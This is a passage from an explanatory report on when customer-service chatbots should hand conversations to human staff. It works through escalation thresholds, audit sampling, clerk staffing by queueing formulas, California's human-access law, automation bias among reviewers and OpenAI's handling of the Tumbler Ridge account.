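A single value of *w* also hides large differences between subjects. If a wrong opening time for the library costs $12, the threshold for that subject is 0.5. If wrong advice to a tenant facing eviction costs $6,000, the threshold is 0.999. No city could check enough conversations to know whether a score of 0.999 is accurate, so sending every eviction case to a person is more practical.

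### Leaving the decision to the model

An operator might prefer to skip the calculation and just tell the model to escalate when it should. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how models choose between acting and escalating. They used four sets of recorded human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. They used a fifth set, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, as a check. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral), though OpenAI's content filters blocked some combinations.

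Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt usually included a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the hint to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

The implicit thresholds were 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B they were above 100%, so on the fitted line these models would escalate most cases even with a perfect hint. The figures are rough because the researchers fitted straight lines to uneven data, but the differences are large enough to matter. An operator that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could lower its effective threshold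 by 38 percentage points without changing any settings.

Size was no guide either. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than GPT-5-nano.

The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. These self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but its self-estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

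To see what changes this behaviour, the researchers set the penalty for a wrong action at four times the penalty for escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B the penalties raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share was 61.9% with longer reasoning alone and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 64.7% to 75.8% with the penalties alone, 73.2% with longer reasoning alone and 87.1% with both. The researchers write in the introduction that stating the penalties alone has no effect, which is roughly true of Qwen but not of GPT-5-mini.

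Training had the largest effect. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model then chose correctly at least 98% of the time on all four tasks, including the film task, which it had not been trained on. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time overall but only 48–68% of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio.

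Training therefore taught the model to do arithmetic that a line of ordinary code can do more reliably. The hint had already supplied the accuracy, which is the hard part to know. An operator would be wiser to keep the threshold outside the model, where staff can see and change it. The experiments also covered only yes-or-no decisions with fixed costs, and they treated the recorded human choice as the correct answer, so the human could never be wrong.

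### Three settings for the city

Suppose the city now combines its chatbot's confidence with subject rules and a check against its own web pages. At full access, the chatbot still handles 10,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them need a person. The city compares three thresholds on the combined score.

| Setting | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Missed per day | Escalated per day | Share of escalations needed | Daily cost if *w* = $120 | Daily cost if *w* = $600 |
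|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 1 | 2,079 | 4.8% | $12,594 | $13,074 |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 5 | 590 | 16.1% | $4,140 | $6,540 |
| Loose | 80% | 1% | 20 | 179 | 44.7% | $3,474 | $13,074 |

At the middle setting, the system escalates 95 of the 100 cases that need a person. It also escalates 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. Each escalation costs $6 and each missed case costs *w*.

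Most escalations are unnecessary at every setting because so few conversations need a person. At the middle setting, 16% of escalations are justified, but the figure would be 95% in a test set where half the conversations needed a person. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which covers a screening step for groups of AI agents, warns that the proportion of faulty cases has to come from natural traffic, not from tests with planted errors.

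The loose setting is cheapest if a missed case costs $120, and the middle setting is cheapest if it costs $600. Going from loose to middle adds 411 escalations and catches 15 more cases, at about $164 per extra catch. Going from middle to strict adds 1,489 escalations and catches only four more cases, at about $2,234 each, so the strict setting is worth using only if a missed case costs more than that.

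Clerks' mistakes further weaken the case for a strict setting. If clerks give a wrong answer 3% of the time, the strict setting produces about 62 clerk errors a day, nearly all in conversations that the chatbot could have handled safely. With missed cases included, the total is about 63 failures a day at the strict setting, 23 at the middle one and 25 at the loose one. These failures aren't equally serious, since a clerk's mistake about library hours does less harm than a missed eviction case.

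Even so, a city might sensibly reopen with the strict setting. While one resident in twenty has access, staff would receive only about 104 conversations a day, and the city would learn more from reading them. At full access, staff may not be able to handle the 2,079 conversations they would receive each day.

### Three ways to reduce escalations

If escalations fall from 590 a day to about 300, the city may have done any of three things.

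The team may have lowered the threshold, which raises the number of missed cases to between 5 and 20. It may also have improved the classifier, perhaps by adding examples of how tenants describe an eviction without using the word. If sensitivity stays at 95% and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%, the system escalates 293 conversations and still misses only five cases.

Or the city may have redefined which cases need a person. Suppose 100 cases a day need a person, 40 of them about notice periods, and the city decides that the chatbot may answer those 40 alone. The number drops to 60, and any missed cases about notice periods are no longer counted, although tenants receive the same answers as before.

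Only a better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more cases or loosening the rule. Loosening the rule can still be right. If clerks only ever read out the notice period from the city's website, the old rule wasted their time. Bachar and colleagues offer a way to find rules that need changing. Their prompts let the model answer that either the evidence or the policy is inconclusive. They send cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and treat an inconclusive policy as a reason to rewrite the guidelines.

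Meta made several changes at once to remove fewer harmless posts from Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave others additional signals and raised the confidence they needed before removing a post. Meta's threshold applies to confidence that a post breaks the rules, so raising it leads to fewer interventions, whereas raising the city's threshold leads to more.

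Meta reported that it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. The company's figure doesn't separate out the effect of better classifiers. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the changes, he said of the higher threshold, "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff". He also narrowed the filters' scope to illegal content and severe violations.

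The city can separate the three explanations by running the old and new systems on the same conversations, labelled under the old definition of a case that needs a person. If the new system misses more of those cases, the threshold has probably moved. If it misses no more of them and raises fewer false alarms, the classifier is better. If the improvement appears only after staff relabel the conversations under the new definition, the city has changed only the definition.

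### Missed cases that staff never see

Suppose staff label only the conversations that reach them. At the middle setting, they read 590 and find 95 that needed a person, but nothing in their records identifies the other five that did. If a manager then switches to the loose setting, the share of escalations that staff judge necessary rises from 16% to 45%. Staff have less to read and see fewer unnecessary escalations, so the system appears to have improved, even though missed cases have quadrupled from five to 20.

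Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only for calls a screener decided to pursue. In simulations, every method that learned from outcomes did worse when it had outcomes only for selected cases.

A system that adjusts itself can have the same problem. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes one that passes questions from a small model to a large one and then to a human expert. It updates its thresholds in batches of ten, using feedback only from questions that reach the expert. In three of four comparisons, it did better over time than a single model that learned in the same way. But if its thresholds drifted too low, it would get less feedback and no direct evidence of the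 errors it let through.

Facebook (2021) acknowledged a similar gap in its statistics. The share of removed hate speech that its systems found before any user reported it rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but the company noted that this rate doesn't measure the hate speech its systems missed. A system could find 97% of removed posts before users reported them and still leave most hate speech online.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, showed that a filter can be highly accurate overall and still miss most toxic comments. They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million comments, of which roughly 100,000 were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, and 58% of those it removed were toxic, but it found only a third of the toxic comments. The Act, an EU law, requires platforms to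 report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, and a platform could satisfy that wording by reporting the 95% figure.

### Audit samples

Meta measures missed cases by having reviewers label samples of what users saw, and measures false alarms by separately sampling the posts it removed. The city similarly uses its audit sample to measure missed cases.

At the middle setting, the chatbot handles 9,410 conversations a day alone, and five of them are missed cases. If staff read 200 of these conversations at random each day, they would find about 0.11 missed cases a day on average (200 × 5/9,410), or one every nine days. They would find none in nearly half of all weeks, so a week without one is very weak evidence that the chatbot has stopped missing cases.

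Measuring the rate accurately takes far longer. Wei and colleagues aimed for an estimate within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence. By the standard formula for random samples, the city would need to read about 180,000 conversations to match that precision, which would take two and a half years at 200 a day. For violations this rare, Meta publishes only an upper limit on the rate.

The city can find missed cases much faster if staff focus on conversations about risky subjects. Suppose 941 of the conversations that the chatbot handles alone each day, a tenth of the total, concern housing, debt or benefits, and that these contain four of the day's five missed cases. If staff read 150 of these and 50 of the rest each day, they can expect to find a missed case about every day and a half, six times as often as if they read 200 chosen at random.

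The city must then correct for the uneven sample. Each sampled conversation from the risky group represents about 6.3 conversations (941/150), and each from the rest represents about 169 (8,469/50). If staff find 19 missed cases in the risky group over 30 days, the estimate for that group is 19 × 6.3/30, or about four a day. Without this correction, the city would estimate that its chatbot misses 30 cases a day instead of five.

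Finding missed cases and estimating their total can require different samples. The 150–50 split makes the estimate only slightly more precise than random sampling does, because each missed case found among the ordinary conversations counts as 169 and can double the month's estimate. With 80 conversations from the risky group and 120 from the rest, staff would find a missed case about every three days, but the city would need only half as many labels as with random sampling to reach the same precision. Wei and colleagues reported a similar reduction in labels, up to half, with their best method. A city that has just reopened its chatbot may reasonably prefer the 150–50 split, which finds more missed cases, since each one can lead to a repair.

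*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), written by five Pinterest employees, describes how the company has done this on a large scale. Each day Pinterest draws a sample that favours widely seen posts and those with high risk scores, then reweights the results. In three policy areas, this method found between 6 and 11.4 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. The risk scores come from the models that enforce the rules, but they affect only a post's chance of selection, so the estimates stay comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds.

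Pinterest can produce 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each area because a language model does most of the labelling and people check some of its work. A city could do the same, but the labelling model may make the same mistakes about housing law as the chatbot, so people would have to check its labels on that subject. The sample must also include some ordinary conversations, or the city will miss risks it did not anticipate.

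### Adjusting the threshold

The city can adjust its system repeatedly, using labels from both escalated conversations and an audit sample. In each round, staff first label the conversations using a written definition of a case that needs a person. In Meta's samples, two people may review the same item, and a third decides if they disagree.

The city then replays old conversations through the system with a different threshold and counts what would have changed. Staff have already read and labeled every conversation that a looser threshold would no longer escalate, so the city can count exactly how many cases it would miss. Switching from middle to loose would mean 411 fewer reviews and 15 more missed cases. The city can estimate how many more cases a stricter threshold would catch only from the audit sample, so that estimate is much less certain. A replay also can't show how a resident would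 have reacted to a different answer, which limits its use for long conversations.

A threshold can easily suit the sample used to choose it but do worse on other cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of this with a model that compares pairs of answers and passes doubtful pairs to GPT-6. When the experimenters chose the threshold that just met their target on a sample of labelled pairs, the system lost more than two points on the remaining pairs in 40–50% of trials, however many labels they used. A more cautious rule, which allowed for sampling error, cut the share of such trials to about 5% with 96 or 192 labels. Setting separate thresholds for the two kinds of question in the data cut it to 0.6% and 0.1%.

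The city can take the same cautious approach but cannot reuse the numbers, because a random sample of 192 of its conversations would contain only about two that need a person. It should also set aside some labelled conversations when choosing a threshold and use them for a final test, as Bachar and colleagues did.

Once the replay supports a change, the city should alter one setting and keep the model, subjects and definitions the same. Even a change in how staff label conversations can look like a change in the system. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and review workflows. Staff could detect an effect like this by relabelling a fixed set of old conversations whenever their guidance changes.

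Next the city compares the live results with the replay. False alarms show up within a day. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. An operator that checks the number of false alarms daily can quickly restore the previous version. Missed cases take longer to show up. With the 150–50 audit sample, staff would find about nine in two weeks if the chatbot misses five a day, and about 18 if it misses ten. After one week they would have found about half as many, and chance could easily hide the difference between the two rates.

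The city then keeps or reverses the change according to a standard it wrote down beforehand. That standard can require less evidence for tightening the threshold than for loosening it. If staff discover that the chatbot has mishandled an eviction, the city can tighten the threshold that afternoon and examine the evidence later, because a mistaken tightening only means some extra reading. The city should wait for the full comparison before loosening it.

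Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, automate part of this cycle. Their method sends everything below the threshold to a person and spot-checks a small random share of the rest. The operator chooses what proportion of the AI's errors may escape review. After each error that a person finds, the threshold moves by

*η(1 − π − α)/π*

where *α* is the permitted proportion, *π* the probability that a person would check that case, and *η* a step size. Dividing by *π* makes up for the errors that spot checks don't reach.

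Suppose the city allows 5% of errors to escape and spot-checks 2% of conversations above the threshold. Staff review every conversation below the threshold, so finding an error there lowers the threshold by 0.05*η*. Finding an error in a spot check raises it by 46.5*η*, or 930 times as much. At the middle setting, these changes nearly cancel out over time, because staff find 95 errors a day below the threshold and one above it about every ten days.

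Gibbs and colleagues prove that the proportion of escaped errors approaches the target even if the confidence scores are poor. The proof assumes that the reviewer is always right, and the guarantee takes effect slowly when errors are rare. With a step size of 0.0001, one bad spot check raises the city's threshold by about 0.005, and it would take more than five years before the theorem could guarantee a result within five percentage points of the target.

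The method may perform much better than this worst case. In tests on two collections of responses to unsafe requests, its simplest version stayed close to its target, while two more efficient versions let slightly too many errors through on one collection. But errors made up 21% and 30% of the cases in those collections, compared with 1% in the city. Because such a method would have so few errors to learn from, the city should have a person approve each change it proposes, especially one that would lower the threshold.

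## Can human staff handle the cases they are sent?

At the middle setting, the hypothetical city's system escalates 590 conversations a day. Suppose the advice desk is open for ten hours and each case takes a clerk eight minutes. On average, 59 cases arrive every hour and require 472 minutes of work, enough to keep about 7.9 clerks busy all the time. Eight clerks could just manage if the cases arrived at regular intervals, but in practice several will arrive at once, and the clerks will have almost no spare time to clear the queue.

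Call centres estimate waits with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang. Let *a* be the average number of busy clerks (7.87 here), *n* the number on duty and *s* the time per case. The chance that a new case has to wait is

*C = A / (A + B)*, where *A = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)* and *B = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!*

and the mean wait is *C × s/(n − a)*.

| Clerks on duty | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait | Cases waiting over 15 minutes |
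|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 57 minutes | 74% |
| 9 | 61% | 4.3 minutes | 7% |
| 10 | 38% | 1.4 minutes | 0.7% |

Adding a ninth clerk greatly shortens the wait because the wait depends on spare capacity, *n* − *a*, which rises from 0.13 of a clerk to 1.13.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average, handling times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), any clerk can take any case and nobody gives up waiting. The 57-minute wait with eight clerks is a long-run average, which the queue would take many working days to reach. If the desk starts each morning with an empty queue, the average wait would be shorter, though waits would tend to lengthen through the day.

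The least realistic assumption is that cases arrive at a steady rate. If 30% more cases than usual arrive at lunchtime, there is enough work for 10.2 clerks, and ten will fall steadily behind. Twelve clerks would keep the mean wait near 2.3 minutes. Ten clerks working ten hours each are paid for 100 hours in total, or about ten minutes per case, which fits the $6 the city budgeted for a review. Cover for lunchtime peaks, illness and training would cost extra.

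### Staffing limits access

At full access, the strict setting escalates 2,079 conversations a day, enough work for 27.7 people. If the city has staff for only 590 cases a day, it can run the strict setting for about 28% of full traffic (590/2,079). It could instead serve everyone at the middle setting and accept about five missed cases a day. It makes sense for a city to choose its threshold and number of users together, because both affect how many cases its clerks must handle.

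A small reopening is easier to staff but uses clerks' time less efficiently. With one resident in twenty admitted, the strict setting produces about 104 cases a day, enough work for 1.4 clerks. Residents would wait 7.4 minutes on average with two clerks and about a minute with three, but each of the three would spend less than half the day on escalated cases. Paying for their spare time is worthwhile if they use it to read the audit sample.

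The city can also protect the most urgent cases by taking them first. Suppose a tenth of escalated cases are urgent and clerks take any waiting urgent case first when they become free. With nine clerks, urgent cases wait about 36 seconds on average and the rest wait 4.7 minutes. With eight clerks, urgent cases still wait only about a minute, but the rest wait 63 minutes. Priority therefore protects urgent cases when clerks are short, without extra staff, provided the system recognises which cases are urgent. The tenant who writes that "he's changing the locks on Friday" gets no benefit if the system files his message under home repairs.

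### A legal limit on waiting

California's Assembly Bill 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, requires large companies to give customers access to a person from 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law covers private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally, so it would not bind a city. A covered business may let a chatbot answer first, but during its normal hours it must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. It must also make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day.

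After a customer reaches an agent, the business must also try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* notes that missing a time limit isn't automatically a violation, because a business shows good faith by having commercially reasonable standards designed to comply. It adds that customers may still try to sue under the state's unfair competition law. California had already required food-delivery platforms to offer human help from January 2026, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*.

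A shorter limit requires more staff. An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), gave businesses five minutes. For fewer than 1% of cases to wait beyond the limit, the hypothetical city would need ten clerks with a 15-minute limit and twelve with a five-minute one.

Business groups opposed the bill. In a letter about an earlier version, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) complained that it covered even free services, but the final text excludes services with a free option. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports another of the chamber's objections, which is harder to answer: a fixed clock would push agents to end calls quickly to reach the next person in the queue.

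That pressure could be strong. By the queue formula, if eight clerks cut each case from eight minutes to seven, the mean wait falls from 57 minutes to under four, slightly better than if a ninth clerk were hired. A manager who looks only at waiting times will see a great success, even if a tenant would have mentioned Friday in the minute that was cut. It makes sense to keep the limit but also check how often residents have to come back with the same problem.

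The case for the law rests partly on evidence that customers prefer to talk to a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis for legislators, cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 28% of that group would wait more than five minutes. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but these answers suggest that a right to a person is much less useful when the queue is long.

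### What a good handover contains

A fast handover doesn't help if the tenant has to start again. The housing officer who takes over the case needs the whole conversation, the reason the system escalated it, the deadline and a phone number in case the chat drops. A chatbot summary can save her time, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that made the case difficult, so she should have the tenant's own words beside it.

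Software companies already sell parts of this. According to PYMNTS, Salesforce said in 2025 that its Agentforce product can offer customers a human agent if it hasn't found a solution within a set time, and that the agent opens the same console the AI used. Genesys, which makes call-centre software, has a partnership in which its virtual agent can pass on the full history. These descriptions come from the sellers and don't establish that customers get better help.

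Payment terms may influence how readily a chatbot hands conversations to a human. Zendesk, another supplier, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This removes one cost of escalating for the operator, but gives the supplier a reason to design a chatbot that escalates less often. An operator with such a contract should set the escalation threshold itself.

Somebody must also be responsible for the case. Once the housing officer accepts it, the chatbot should stop advising the tenant about the eviction, and the case should stay with her until she closes it or a named colleague accepts it. Otherwise the tenant could receive two different answers, or none because each member of staff thinks another has replied. If she needs the landlord's account, she is still responsible for calling the tenant back.

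The chatbot should tell the tenant that it is passing his case to a person, roughly how long this will take, what that person will be able to read and what the tenant can safely do in the meantime. It should promise a handover only if staff are on duty. If he writes at nine on Thursday evening, when no staff are on duty, and is told that "an agent will be with you shortly", he could lose his home while waiting.

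Keeping one desk open around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs of 40 hours, without counting sick leave or holidays. A city that can't afford this could answer eviction cases with a fixed message, written by its housing staff, that gives the number of an emergency service, and put those cases first in the morning queue. The tenant with a Friday deadline should get a call as soon as the desk opens. If no emergency service exists, the city has a good reason to leave housing questions out of the first stage of its relaunch.

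Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature launched in May 2026, is an example of a narrower handover. It lets an adult name another adult whom OpenAI may alert if conversations suggest a serious risk of self-harm (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The contact has to accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring later detects a possible crisis, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact directly.

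A small team of specially trained people reviews each case before any alert goes out. The alert gives the general reason for concern and encourages the contact to check in, but includes no details of the chat. OpenAI says it aims to finish these reviews in under an hour, but gives no figures on how long they take or how many alerts turn out to be mistaken. An hour can be a long time in a crisis, although ChatGPT is also supposed to direct the user to helplines and emergency services where appropriate.

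The design handles privacy well because the user chose the contact and knows in advance that the contact may be alerted. It helps much less when the user has nobody to name or the contact's phone is off. For those users, the handover to a human still depends on ChatGPT persuading them to call a helpline.

### Trying out human helpers

Meta tried a different handover in September 2026 and soon withdrew it. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report based on internal company posts, describes how Meta's AI assistant, Muse, could phone American businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote. Some businesses weren't willing to talk to it, and one employee who had tried to reach his insurance company said "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI".

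Meta then let Muse pass requests to human contractors, who placed the calls. It turned the feature on for half of its employees but not for the public, and provided a group for employees who wanted to opt out. An employee who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill read in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. Others objected that private information could reach call centres by mistake. A Meta vice-president said that starting without proper disclosures was "a miss" and that the company had rolled the feature back for now.

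The same vice-president wrote that, in some tests, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. She said only that the AI's rate was lower. Without knowing that rate, how Meta assigned the calls or how it defined success, outsiders can't tell how much the contractors helped. The result also concerns businesses that refuse to speak to a machine, a problem that the city's residents don't have.

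The test is more useful as a warning about disclosure. Users had reason to believe an automated system was handling their affairs, and Meta had advertised Muse's security at launch. Before residents type anything private, a city should tell them that a clerk may read their messages. It should also train and check the clerks as carefully as it checks the chatbot. Meta's spokesman said employees' response to the test had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the company would release the feature only with proper disclosures.

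### When the reviewer gets it wrong

Clerks can be wrong as well as slow, and the way the system presents a case affects how often they are wrong. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) describes six ways to divide work between a chatbot and a person. In one, the chatbot recommends an answer and the person decides. In another, the chatbot only prepares the case and the person writes the reply. The two may look almost the same on a staffing plan, but in the first the clerk reads the chatbot's answer before forming her own view.

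Relying on an AI's answer can be harmful when the answer is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

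The result should worry an operator that shows its clerks a fluent draft saying that landlords may refuse housing vouchers. Rating images under test conditions is different from answering tenants, and the city's staff can look up the law. But when the chatbot is confidently wrong, the clerks' error rate could be far higher than the 3% assumed earlier.

Staff may also overlook the cases that need a person, because most escalated cases don't. At the middle setting, 84% of escalated cases didn't need a person, and at the strict setting 95% didn't. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

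Suppose clerks follow a similar pattern and wrongly dismiss 13% of the cases that need them at the middle setting and 20% at the strict one. At the middle setting, the chatbot misses five cases and the clerks dismiss about 12 of the other 95, so 17 residents a day go without help. At the strict setting, the chatbot misses only one, but the clerks dismiss about 20 of the other 99, so 21 residents go without help and the extra escalations would do more harm than good.

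These percentages come from a search for objects in pictures, so the calculation only illustrates the danger. Unlike a tool hidden in a picture, a resident talking to a clerk can object when the clerk tries to close the case. The danger is greater where staff read flagged conversations without joining them and decide whether to act, because the user may never know that anyone looked.

Telling staff to concentrate is a weak remedy. In a later series of experiments, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to make people search more carefully, and most failed. Short retraining periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback on participants' answers did work. Performance then held up when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

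The city could copy this by mixing old cases with known answers into the queue and telling clerks afterwards how they did. Twenty such cases a day would raise the number of clerks needed from 7.9 to 8.1. Eight clerks could no longer keep up, but ten could easily absorb the extra work. An operator with no spare staff time therefore can't use one of the better-tested ways of keeping reviewers alert.

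The most promising remedy for deference is to make the clerk think before she sees the draft. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 participants who made decisions with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply explaining the AI's reasoning did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

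That dislike matters in a busy office, where clerks will find ways around a step that slows them down. It would be reasonable to hide the draft only for questions about housing, debt and benefits, where a mistake does the most harm, and to show it for questions about library hours. Staff should also reread a random sample of the cases their colleagues closed as needing no action. The chatbot's audit sample won't catch cases that clerks closed wrongly, because it contains only conversations that never reached a clerk.

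### The reviewer's threshold

Even an alert reviewer has to decide how much evidence justifies acting. The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how much can depend on that decision. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police.

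On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The automated system had found the account and passed it to people eight months before the attack, which is what a city would want its escalation system to do.

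O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. She wrote that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. She wrote that the company would refer the account under the new criteria if it discovered the account now.

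OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but found Van Rootselaar's second account only after the police released her name. O'Leary promised to strengthen that system, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds for automatic detection. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* said it was unclear whether the changes would also apply in other countries.

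The letter says work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months ago", but it doesn't date the new rule or say whether anyone applied it to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. An operator that loosens its criteria should apply the new ones to its old decisions, just as the city replays old conversations before it changes the chatbot's threshold. Otherwise the new rule protects people only from users the system flags after the change.

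By April 2026, OpenAI was describing a review process with several stages in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated tools flag an account, and trained reviewers read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria, after which the company may notify the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A mistake at any stage can stop a dangerous case from reaching the next, and the post gives no error rates. Users can appeal against bans, which helps to reveal false alarms but not cases where the company wrongly decided against calling the police, because nobody appeals against those decisions.

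The reviewers' decision follows the same logic as the chatbot's. If *v* is the chance that a report would prevent an attack, *H* the harm of the attack and *F* the harm of a mistaken report, the company should refer the case to the police when *vH > F*, or *v > F/H*. If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken report, the company should report any case where the chance of preventing an attack is above one in 10,000. For each attack prevented at that threshold, the police would receive thousands of reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

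That ratio is invented, and people disagree sharply about the real one. A mistaken report could send armed police to the home of a novelist or a teenager with a dark sense of humour. If people learn that the police may see their conversations, some who have violent thoughts may stop discussing them, including those a chatbot might have steered towards help.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting could harm privacy. He saw no significant difference between such standards and requiring Google to monitor emails and report on them. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that companies like OpenAI already hold vast amounts of sensitive information and have great discretion over how they use it, and that compulsory reporting would add to existing concerns about surveillance. Daily Sabah's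 *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reports that Canadian regulators separately found that OpenAI broke privacy laws while developing ChatGPT, which makes these concerns harder to dismiss.

One weakness in Geist's comparison is that OpenAI's staff had already read these messages and judged them serious enough to ban the user, so the privacy loss from monitoring had largely happened. The remaining choice was whether to tell anyone else. That favours a duty to report a narrow class of cases that a person has reviewed, but it doesn't justify new scanning. Solomon argued that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake".

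A looser rule also moves the staffing problem to the police. Like the city's clerks, officers who receive hundreds of reports, nearly all about harmless people, face a long queue and are tempted to dismiss the next one. Referrals will do more good if they include the reviewer's reasons and reach someone with time to act, so the direct contact that O'Leary promised may matter as much as the new criteria.

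No one can say whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI says it would now report the account, but it knows what happened next, and the warning signs may seem clearer in hindsight than they did to the reviewers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

The shooter's messages would help settle whether the reviewers misapplied a reasonable rule or correctly applied a bad one. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that OpenAI had refused to give them to the government of British Columbia, which announced a lawsuit against the company in California in September 2026. By the end of October, OpenAI was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case.

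## What evidence justifies widening access?

Engineers have long released new software in steps, and a phased relaunch borrows their method. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. A company sends a small share of its traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one, which serves as the control. If the new version produces many more errors, engineers roll it back.

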